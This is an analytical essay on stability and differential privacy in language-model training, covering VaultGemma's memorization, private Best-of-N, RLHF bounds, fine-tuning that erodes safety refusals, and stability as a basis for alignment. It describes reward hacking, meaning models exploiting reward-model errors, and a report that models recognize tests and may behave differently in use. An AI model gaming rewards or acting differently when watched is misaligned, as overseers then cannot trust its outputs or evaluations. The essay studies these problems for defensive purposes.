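VaultGemma, which guarantees ε ≤ 2 per sequence of 1,024 tokens, gives an idea of how much accuracy private training loses at a larger scale. The table shows its benchmark scores, in percent, as reported in *VaultGemma*, alongside those of two models trained without privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
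| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

The developers describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. It scores below GPT-2, from 2019, on three of their six shared benchmarks. As Feldman's theory would suggest, its largest loss relative to Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, which depends on recalling specific facts. Privacy may not account for the whole difference, because Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe.

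**Scaling laws.** The developers chose VaultGemma's size and training schedule with the help of experiments in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covered models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. The most important quantity was the noise in the average gradient at each step. Up to a point, larger batches reduce this noise by spreading it over more records. For a fixed amount of computation, private training therefore works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than non-private training. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

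Extra computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss reaches its minimum at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering it further requires data from more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a model with a billion parameters optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

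VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over its dataset. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20. At the usual ratio, the same computation could train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

When Google released VaultGemma, it described the model as, to its knowledge, the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. There is no clear sign of a larger one since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

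### What the private model still memorizes

To test for memorization, VaultGemma's developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, but every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test with text that was more likely to have been memorized. It used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. It defined an approximate copy as one that differs from the original by less than 10%.

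| Model | Exact copies | Exact or approximate copies |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1B) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma (7B) | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate of exact copies rose to 9.8%. Its rates are about 30% lower than those of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because Llama 3.2 was trained on different data and Gemma 2 is twice as large.

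These results don't contradict the guarantee. It counts each copy of a repeated text separately, so only the weaker group-privacy bound applies to repeated passages. One of the passages contained a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 digits, and VaultGemma completed the last 20 digits from the first 20, which nobody could do by guessing. Under the bound, the probability of completing the hash is at most about four in ten million if it occurred in five training sequences, and at most 0.8% if it occurred in ten. The hash therefore probably occurred in more than ten. Diwan and colleagues can't check this because the training data aren't public, but repeated sampling of the same documents could easily have turned five copies into more than ten.

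They also asked VaultGemma for contact details 200 times, using common first names. Two answers matched information about real people on the web. This is weak evidence of memorization, since a model can produce a real name or address by chance.

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* acknowledges that the model can learn a fact that appears in many sequences, and recommends a guarantee for each user where it is clear who contributed which data. Without one, a person whose address appears on dozens of web pages gets little protection.

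### Who bears the loss

A per-sequence guarantee favors common knowledge over rare knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the original articles were all written after its release. The private model often made false claims about what it hadn't learned instead of simply leaving it out.

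They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times. The test was small, with only five facts at each frequency, and larger batches might lower the thresholds.

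The same mechanism can harm small groups of people. Feldman gives an example with ten possible labels and two groups, one with 50,000 records and the other with 10,000. Each group has 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Limiting memorization to ½, which has the same effect on error as private labels with ε ≈ 1.8, raises error by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. The number of subpopulations also matters. In a group with 50,000 records but 25,000 subpopulations, error rises by about 3.1 points.

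Feldman cites experiments consistent with this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy more for less well-represented groups, and Hooker and colleagues found that compressing models had a similar effect. In another study, the images that private models got wrong but ordinary models got right were mostly outliers or atypical examples, such as an unusually written 3.

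Collecting more data from the smaller group reduces the disparity. In Feldman's example, raising that group's sample from 10,000 records to 50,000 would cut its loss from 3.5 points to 1.5. Feldman also suggests using a larger ε for the group that loses more, which would improve its accuracy but weaken privacy for people whose records are often the easiest to recognize.

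## Stability in preference training, response selection and fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices to score any response. Developers then train the language model to give responses with high scores. The choices can reveal the opinions of the people who made them, and some choices may be mistaken or malicious.

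The usual model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every response has a true reward and that people prefer a response with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). This probability is 73% if r₁ is higher by 1.

A reward model only approximates the true reward, so a model trained on its scores can raise them by exploiting its errors, for instance by writing longer answers if the reward model overrates length. This is called reward hacking. To limit it, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the response distributions of the trained model and the original model.

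### A stability bound for preference training

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply uniform stability to RLHF. They treat the n training prompts as the records and use the penalized reward on a prompt in place of the loss. They prove that replacing one training prompt changes the penalized reward on any prompt by at most order 1/√n. The gap in average penalized reward between training prompts and new ones is therefore also at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of parameters.

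The theorem's assumptions are strong. Training uses the true reward, which is a linear function of fixed features with an unknown parameter vector θ*. The gradient on the training prompts is V(θ* − θ), where V is the average covariance matrix of the features. If V has no zero eigenvalues, the gradient is zero only at θ*, so replacing a prompt doesn't change the solution. Instability comes only from directions in feature space that the prompts don't cover, and the theorem assumes that the uncovered part of any feature vector shrinks like 1/n.

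For T steps of stochastic gradient ascent, the bound becomes T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), ignoring constants and logarithms. Making the first term as small as the second takes n⁴ steps, or 10¹² steps for 1,000 prompts. Li and colleagues tested the theory only in small simulations. Because training uses the true reward, the theorem covers overfitting to the prompts but not reward hacking.

### Labels that are both private and corrupted

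*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) studies preference labels passed through randomized response, which keeps a label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise flips it. Each label also has a probability η of coming from an arbitrary distribution. This form of corruption is weaker than the usual one in robust statistics, where an adversary sees all the records and chooses which to replace.

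Randomized response flips labels at random, which pulls the average label towards an even split. To undo this, the learner multiplies the remaining signal by c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 4.1 for ε = 0.5. The multiplication enlarges any corruption added after the flipping by the same factor, but it only restores earlier corruption to its original size, because that corruption shrank with the signal.

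Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, labels are randomly flipped for privacy with ε = 0.5, and an attacker changes a random 5% of the labels to B. If the attacker acts before the flipping, the learner estimates that 57% prefer A. If the attacker acts afterwards, the estimate is 49%, which reverses the majority. A malicious user can cause this second kind of corruption by skipping the flipping and sending a chosen label.

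Weng and colleagues bound how far the trained model's expected true reward falls short of a comparison model's. With n labels, |Π| candidate models and failure probability β, the bounds are

κ[c(ε)√(log(|Π|/β)/n) + η] if corruption comes first, and

κ[c(ε)√(log(|Π|/β)/n) + c(ε)η] if privacy comes first.

Earlier bounds had √η and √(c(ε)η) as their last terms. For η = 0.01 with corruption first, the last term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Lower bounds for simpler problems show that the dependence on n, ε and η can't be improved. But for rewards between 0 and R, κ contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R = 5, so the bounds are more useful for comparing the two orders than for predicting the actual error. The privacy guarantee also covers only the labels, not the prompts or responses.

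### Choosing the best of N responses

A developer can also use a reward model without further training the language model. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. This favours responses whose scores are too high, much as picking the classifier with the best test score favours classifiers that scored well by chance. If all the responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are normal with standard deviation 0.35, the chosen response's score is too high by 0.54 on average for N = 10, 0.88 for N = 100 and 1.35 for N = 10,000.

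*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in this setting as the point past some threshold, such as a certain N, where true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

Whether Best-of-N is optimal depends on how performance and reward-model error are measured. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that it can be suboptimal in expected true reward when the reward model has a given mean squared error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the win rate, the probability that the chosen response is better than an ordinary one. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two ordinary responses. Under these measures, Best-of-N is optimal if the developer chooses N well, but reward hacking still occurs if N is too large.

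### Private Best-of-N

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to every score before picking the highest. They use Gumbel noise with scale b, for which the probability of picking response i has a simple form called softmax:

e^(rᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/b),

where rᵢ is the score of response i before the noise. Both of their main results follow from this formula.

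**Privacy.** Suppose replacing one person's preference data changes any score by at most Δ. If b = 2Δ/ε, the softmax formula is the exponential mechanism applied to the reward model's scores, so the method satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. This guarantee holds only if the language model was not trained on the same preference data.

**Reward hacking.** As N grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the original model's distribution multiplied by e^(r/b) and rescaled to sum to 1. This distribution also maximizes the average score r minus b times the KL divergence from the original model, so for large N the noise has nearly the same effect as the usual KL penalty.

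Suppose the errors in the scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and independent of the true reward. Multiplying a normal density e^(−x²/(2s²)) by e^(x/b) shifts its mean from 0 to s²/b. The chosen response's average error therefore approaches s²/b as the developer draws more responses. For s = 0.35 and b = 0.25, this limit is 0.49. Under ordinary Best-of-N, the average error grows without limit, in proportion to s√(log N), like the largest of N normal errors.

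**The threshold.** Too little noise allows reward hacking, and too much discards useful information in the scores. Jain and colleagues compare their method with any alternative way of choosing responses. Let C measure how far the alternative departs from the original model. For example, picking at random from the better half of the original model's responses gives C = 2. For large N, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

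bC + s²/b + s√C.

The first two terms are equal at b = s/√C, where the total is 3s√C. Privacy requires b to be at least 2Δ/ε, and this choice of b is large enough whenever

ε ≥ 2Δ√C/s.

For s = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold above which Jain and colleagues call privacy "free" is ε ≈ 0.8. A developer who would accept a larger ε should still use b ≈ 0.25, because using the minimum noise for ε = 8, which is b = 0.025, would raise s²/b to 4.9.

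### How free the privacy is

"Free" describes the bound, and the noise can still lower the actual reward in a particular case. Huang and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee a shortfall below s√C/4 for every reward model with error s, and private Best-of-N comes within a factor of 12 of that limit. But if errors are normal and independent of the true reward, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so ordinary Best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. For example, if half of all responses have a true reward of 1 and half have 0, private Best-of-N with b = 0.25 picks a good response about 98% of the time for large N, while ordinary Best-of-N approaches 100%.

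The derivation shows that noise limits how much the reward model overrates the chosen response. Best-of-N can lose true reward only if the errors have another form, such as rare but very large errors on bad responses. For such errors, the simple threshold formula doesn't hold, and the bound on reward hacking becomes much weaker.

The finite-N part of the bound is also large. For rewards between 0 and R, it is of order Re^(R/b)/√N. With b = 0.25, reducing e^(R/b)/√N to 1 requires about 3,000 responses if R = 1 and more than 10¹⁷ if R = 5.

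The privacy guarantee requires a value for Δ, but there is no useful bound on Δ for an ordinarily trained neural reward model. In their experiments, Jain and colleagues set Δ to the full range of the scores. The guarantee then holds even if someone replaces the entire preference dataset, but only because the choice of response depends so little on the scores. For one reward model with a range of 0.39, b = 1 gives ε = 0.78, and a response with the highest possible score is only 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with the lowest. With b = 0.1 it is 49 times as likely, but ε rises to 7.8. Privacy loss also accumulates with each answered prompt. At ε = 0.78 per prompt, the total after 64 prompts is about 50 by simple addition.

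A very stable reward model, on the other hand, needs little noise for privacy, and the noise provides the protection against reward hacking. If Δ is 0.001 instead of 0.1, ε = 0.8 requires only b = 0.0025, and s²/b is 49, so there is practically no limit on reward hacking.

### A second method, and the experiments

The threshold depends on C, which a developer usually doesn't know. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a second method, Private Inference-Time Pessimism, with separate settings for privacy and reward hacking. It first uses a batch of responses to compute a cut-off score and adds Gaussian noise to it. It then goes through new responses one at a time, adds Gaussian noise to each score, and accepts a response with a probability that rises with its margin above the cut-off. The cut-off limits reward hacking even without noise. (In Private Best-of-N, Gaussian noise would not work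 as well as Gumbel noise, because the choice would revert to ordinary Best-of-N as N grows.)

They tested both methods with several small language models and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when N = 4,096. The last column shows results for the second method without noise.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Private Best-of-N | Private Pessimism | Pessimism, no noise |
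|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma | −1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Armo | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

With the two weaker reward models, ordinary Best-of-N reduced accuracy below the original model's, and adding noise prevented this. When the reward model is good, however, noise can reduce the gains from Best-of-N. On harder maths problems, with Gemma-2-2B as the language model and the Llama reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 20.5% and Private Best-of-N by only 7.5%. On open-ended questions, Best-of-N showed no reward hacking up to N = 4,096 and won about 92% of comparisons with the original model, while the private version won about 89%.

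These experiments are better evidence about reward hacking than about privacy, because Jain and colleagues chose the amount of noise that gave the best accuracy. They also compared the two private methods at equal noise rather than equal privacy. In their example with b = 1, Private Best-of-N has ε = 0.78, while Private Pessimism has ε = 3.85 and a δ of 0.01, which is far too large for a serious privacy guarantee.

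### Fine-tuning can undo safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless data can weaken these refusals. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 programming tasks. In a second version, harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

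The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests the model complied with. "Replay" mixes one stored safety example into the fine-tuning data for every 20 task examples and penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples.

| Task | Harmless data | Harmless data, replay | 10% harmful data | 10% harmful data, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 2.3 |
| Film reviews | 6.2 | 0.7 | 78.3 | 5.9 |
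| Programming | 46.4 | 0.5 | 86.9 | 1.7 |

Replay lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 24.8% to 22.0% when the data were harmless. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. After fine-tuning on maths with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% without replay.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly, as Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on various datasets and gave them 520 harmful requests. Another language model rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings for models in which all the parameters were fine-tuned.

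| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected general instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The bad medical advice affected behaviour well outside medicine, since the harmful requests were not specifically medical. Harmless data did not always do damage. When Springer and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters on the maths problems, Llama's rating was 1.10, about the same as before.

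### A geometric explanation

Springer and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions in parameter space. If a model has a billion parameters and 100 sensitive directions, a random update has about a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it should do almost no harm. But fine-tuning updates aren't random, and the gradient changes direction during training.

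For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. Safety depends only on y, and moving y away from 0 adds λy²/2 to the safety loss. The fine-tuning loss is −x − kxy, and training starts at x = y = 0. The first step changes only x, so it looks safe. But once x is above 0, gradient descent also changes y. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about kt²/2, so the safety loss increases by about λk²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time makes that increase about 16 times as large.

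Springer and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for general models early in training, if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the parameters into the sensitive directions, as k does here. This could explain why some safety failures seem sudden and why checking only the first gradient may miss them.

Their experiments confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They measure how much the total weight change overlaps with those directions, but not the curvature effect. When they trained all the parameters, this overlap was larger for most of the damaging datasets, though not clearly so for the selected general instructions. When they trained a small set of added parameters instead, the overlap didn't clearly predict damage. They describe the damage as inevitable, but this is true only if the curvature condition holds. Replay adds safety examples to the fine-tuning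 loss, which can change both its gradient and its curvature.

### Why per-record stability allows this

A stability bound for fine-tuning compares two models fine-tuned on neighbouring datasets. It doesn't compare either of them with the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. For example, two sets of 5,000 maths problems that differ in one problem could each produce a model that complies with 66% of harmful requests.

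Treating safety training and fine-tuning as one algorithm with 15,000 records doesn't help much. Replacing all 5,000 maths problems with other data can change the loss by up to 5,000γ, which is 0.33 if γ = 1/15,000. If γ = 1/√15,000, the bound exceeds 1 after 123 replacements. With differential privacy at ε = 0.001, far stricter than in any language model described so far, the group-privacy factor for 5,000 records is still e⁵, or about 148.

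Small effects of individual examples can add up to a large change. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, a gradient-based search selected 100 instructions from the same harmless collection as the random ones, and these raised Llama's rating from 1.76 to 3.70, almost half of the scale. If the random instructions were replaced with the selected ones one at a time, each replacement would need to move the rating by an average of only 0.5% of the scale to produce this change. With 100 records, even an algorithm with γ = 1/n = 0.01 could allow that. A search can pick examples that all push the model in the same direction, whereas the effects of randomly chosen examples can partly cancel.

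## Would a stable learner be a safe one? The argument, premise by premise

Alignment is the effort to make AI models pursue the goals that people intend. A case for basing it on stability could have four premises:

1. Privacy, generalization, robustness and resistance to reward hacking are all forms of insensitivity to some change in the input.
2. Securing one of them helps to secure the others at an acceptable cost.
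3. A developer can establish the property for a real training run.
4. A stable learner that behaves well in training and in tests will behave well in use.

Different researchers have defended parts of this argument, mostly without alignment in mind.

### One definition for many kinds of change

The first premise gets its best support from a very general definition. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, start with a distribution over pairs (Z, Z′), where Z is an algorithm's original input and Z′ is a changed version. For an algorithm A with outputs in [0,1], they measure instability by

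E[(A(Z) − A(Z′))²].

Z′ can be the dataset without one record, or with some values corrupted or missing. Z can also include the tuning parameters or the starting point of training. Averaging A's outputs over many randomly altered copies of the input reduces all these kinds of instability. The better the random alterations hide the difference between Z and Z′, the closer the two averages are.

But someone has to choose the distribution over pairs, and an algorithm can be stable for one choice and unstable for another. The random alterations also depend on the kind of change. Barber and Samworth use random subsets of the records against deletion, added noise against corruption, and extra missing entries against missing data. If about 1% of the entries in a table are missing, for reasons unrelated to their values, their method has to hide about 10% of the entries to keep the mean squared change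 below 0.1. The definition also doesn't capture privacy, because a mean with the whole dataset written into its later decimal places is stable by this measure.

A shared form still gives researchers a useful common language, because one theorem then covers many kinds of change and proofs carry over from one field to another. But the rest of the argument also requires a property that a single algorithm can have for all the relevant changes at once.

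### What one guarantee buys of another

Theorems support the second premise. Differential privacy implies uniform stability and keeps the answers to adaptively chosen queries valid. The equivalence theorems show how to convert private learners into replicable ones and back. Private Best-of-N uses the same noise to protect privacy and to counter reward hacking.

How much accuracy is lost depends on which kind of stability the second aim needs. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) compares two conditions. Worst-case stability limits how far an estimate can move when any one record in any dataset is replaced. Average-case stability also applies to every dataset, but it limits the average movement across the records that could be replaced.

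Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a distribution that can produce arbitrarily large values but whose mean square is at most 1. With n = 10,000 records, an estimator can reach the usual accuracy while a random replacement moves it by at most 0.0024 on average. If β is the largest change that any replacement may cause, the best mean squared error is about

1/(nβ)² + 1/n,

ignoring constants. At β = 0.001 the first term is 0.01, a hundred times the second. Matching the usual accuracy requires a β of about 0.01. For an estimate like this one, average-case stability is enough to bound the expected generalization gap, but privacy and protection against a poisoner need the worst case. The cheaper guarantee therefore doesn't supply the more expensive one. Some aims also conflict, since private training can make predictions less robust to altered test inputs.

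However, the tradeoff is sometimes close to zero. For numbers in a fixed range, Chakraborty and colleagues find that the two kinds of stability are equally demanding up to a constant factor, and the ordinary mean already has both. But text contains many rare facts that appear in only a few records, so it resembles the harder example more than this one. The second premise holds for some pairs of aims and some tasks, so a developer has to check each case.

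### Why testing can't confirm stability

Suppose a developer wants to confirm that removing one training record rarely changes a prediction on a new input by more than 0.05. Let u be the true probability of a larger change, and u₀ the highest acceptable probability. A black-box test can run the training algorithm on any datasets and examine the results, but it can't use the algorithm's code. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) calls such a test valid if it certifies an unstable algorithm (u > u₀) as stable with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the data distribution.

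The obvious test divides the data into m separate datasets of size n. It trains on each one with and without a single record, and counts how often the prediction on a fresh input changes too much. When m is small, the algorithm passes only if this never happens, and a stable algorithm passes with probability

α[(1 − u)/(1 − u₀)]^m.

Let α = u₀ = 0.1. With one dataset, a perfectly stable algorithm passes with probability 0.11, while an unstable one can pass with probability 0.10. Ensuring that the perfectly stable algorithm passes takes 22 datasets and 44 training runs. If u₀ is 0.01, it takes 230 datasets and 460 runs.

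Kim and Barber prove that for data with continuous values, no valid black-box test can beat this formula. Resampling the same records or simulating new ones doesn't help. The algorithm might work well except when one particular value appears in its training data, and a test that never includes that value can't rule this out. Knowing that the algorithm produces only linear models hardly helps either, because the difficulty lies in the algorithm, not the models.

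*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to other kinds of data and to limited computing power, and shows that only an exhaustive search can make up for a shortage of data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5120 possible sequences of 1,024 tokens, so nobody can search them all. Even with unlimited data, the formula applies with m as the number of full-size training runs, because training might fail for some share of random seeds and each run tries only one seed.

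A developer who trains a large model once therefore learns almost nothing about its stability from black-box testing. Tests can still reveal instability, as the poisoning experiments did. Uniform stability is even harder to confirm because it covers every possible dataset. Kim and Barber consider it unsuitable as a target for statistical inference.

### Stability by design and by computation

These limits apply only to tests that ignore how the algorithm works. Private training avoids them because its guarantee follows from clipping and noise, and so can be checked without retraining the model. VaultGemma has such a guarantee for all of its pretraining, but is considerably less accurate as a result.

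Bagging is another way to build in stability. It trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and averages the models' predictions. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) proves a stability guarantee for any base algorithm with predictions in [0,1]. The proof is short if each subset includes each record independently with probability p and the number of subsets is unlimited.

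1. Removing record i leaves only the subsets without it. This changes the average prediction by cᵢ/(1 − p), where cᵢ is the covariance between a subset's prediction and the presence of record i.
2. The presence of one record is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so the sum of cᵢ²/(p(1 − p)) over all records is at most the variance of the predictions.
3. The variance of numbers in [0,1] is at most ¼. The squared change, averaged over the n records, is therefore at most p/(4n(1 − p)).

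For n = 10,000 and p = ½, the bound is 0.000025, so the root-mean-square change is at most 0.005. At most 1% of the records can each change a given prediction by more than 0.05. Barber and Samworth apply a privacy argument to the same procedure. The distributions of subsets with and without a given record differ by ½ in total variation, so this argument gives a bound of 0.5 on the root-mean-square change, which is a hundred times larger. They conclude that stability is not simply a consequence of privacy.

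Bagging protects much less against the worst record. Suppose a learner predicts 1 for inputs in its training set and 0 for all others. If each subset holds half the data (p = ½), the bagged prediction for each training input is ½, and removing that input's record lowers it to 0. Bagging therefore doesn't prevent this learner from overfitting. Reducing the worst change to 0.01 requires subsets with only 1% of the data. Bagging can also require many models. By the general bound of Soloff and colleagues, it takes about 4,800 to guarantee that at most 2% of removals change a prediction by more than 0.1.

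A third approach computes a bound for a particular training run. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use Abstract Gradient Training to find every parameter value that training could reach if k records were replaced, and bound the resulting change in loss. The expected generalization gap is an average over all datasets, so they also bound the instability at datasets further from the developer's own. They multiply each bound by e^(−k/√n), where k is the number of records that differ from the developer's dataset, and take the largest result, B. With 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most about 3.9B.

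The method takes only a constant number of certification runs, but its certificates must cover many changes at once. Suppose n = 10,000, the loss lies in [0,1], and the certificate gives no information beyond r replacements. Then the computed B is at least e^(−r/100), so lowering the bound on the gap to 0.1 requires a useful certificate for about 365 simultaneous replacements.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small networks and on classifiers that use the outputs of existing language models. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other provable ones, but they loosened with deeper networks and longer training. In the language-model tests, the certificates covered only the added classifier. For pretraining a large model, private training is still the only one of the three methods shown to be practical.

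### From good test results to good behaviour

For prompts from a fixed distribution, the fourth premise follows from the replace-one identity. Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If γ = 0.002 and a model is expected to respond harmfully to 0.1% of its training prompts, its expected rate of harmful responses to new prompts is at most 0.3%, however large the model is. This is a safety guarantee, but three cases show how much it depends on its conditions.

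A model that refuses every request is perfectly stable and never gives harmful instructions. This doesn't refute the premise if good behaviour in training includes being helpful, but a strict enough stability requirement makes every learner resemble a constant. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate the exact loss of accuracy for estimating the mean of n numbers in [0,1]. Suppose replacing one record may move the estimate by at most 1/(2n), half as much as it can move the ordinary mean. Changing all n records from 0 to 1 then moves the estimate by at most ½, while the true mean moves by 1, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. The best such estimator moves the ordinary mean halfway towards ½. Its worst-case root-mean-square error is 0.25 with either a hundred or a million records. Without the requirement, the lowest possible worst-case errors are 0.045 and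 0.0005.

**A wrongly specified goal.** Suppose that raters overrate long answers by 0.5 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model. They would choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. A reward model trained on 10,000 such comparisons can be uniformly stable, private and replicable, and it will still favour longer answers. Its generalization gap can be tiny, because new raters share the bias. Stability limits the influence of any one rater, so it does not correct an error that is present in all the records.

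Stability still has some value in this case, although the developer can't use it to work out what the goal should have been. A bias that reappears in every training run is easier to find and study than one that comes and goes. Noise in the choice of responses can also reduce the damage. With Private Best-of-N at a noise scale of 0.25, an answer overrated by 0.5 is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as an equally good answer that is rated correctly, whereas ordinary Best-of-N would always choose the overrated answer over the other.

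**Data unlike the training data.** The replace-one identity relies on exchanging a training record with a new one from the same distribution. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) points out that even the training data of language models don't fit the classical assumption of independent draws from one distribution, because they mix many sources of varying quality. If the distribution of prompts in use is at total variation distance v from the training distribution, the harm rate can rise by as much as v. With v = 0.1, the guarantee in the example weakens from 0.3% to 10.3%, and a more stable learner can lower that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points. Users who search for prompts that defeat the model's training can make v close to 1.

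The bagging guarantee holds for any test input, including inputs unlike the training data, but it ensures only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner that has to find a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, given that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, both fit these data, but for the input 0 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9.

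One learner could choose among the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and another among the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second learner is equivalent to subtracting x³ − 4x² from every label, running the first learner, and adding x³ − 4x² back to the function it returns. The two are therefore equally stable in the worst case, but their predictions at 0 differ. Choosing between them requires an assumption that neither the data nor the stability condition provides.

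A developer can respond by testing the model on a wider range of prompts, but the tests also have to resemble real use in the ways that affect behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often recognize that they may be in a test, so their behaviour in tests may not represent their behaviour in use.

### Changes that ought to matter

Another objection applies even if all four premises hold. Safety sometimes requires a model to change greatly in response to a small change in its input, and stability conditions limit helpful changes as much as harmful ones.

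Suppose a training record gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug, and the developer corrects it and retrains the model. If the model would have given the right dose with probability 1% without the correction, then under pure differential privacy with ε = 2, the correction can raise this to at most 7.4%. Reaching 90% takes at least three corrected records by the group-privacy bound, and probably many more in practice. The same inequality limits an attacker who replaces a correct dose with a wrong one, because it doesn't depend on whether the new record is true.

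Test inputs raise the same problem. The sentences "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word. If a certificate covered every one-word change, the model would have to recommend the same treatment for both.

In reply, a developer could make a model stable only to selected changes, by training privately on users' data and making corrections through prompt instructions or a small trusted dataset that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. The model stays correctable, but an attacker who gains access to the instructions or the trusted dataset has the same influence as the developer.

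More generally, a developer could write two lists of pairs of inputs. The outputs must be at most c apart for pairs on the first list, whose difference shouldn't matter, and at least C apart for pairs on the second, whose difference should. If a chain of k unimportant changes connects a pair on the second list, the triangle inequality limits their outputs to at most kc apart, so the lists conflict if C is greater than kc.

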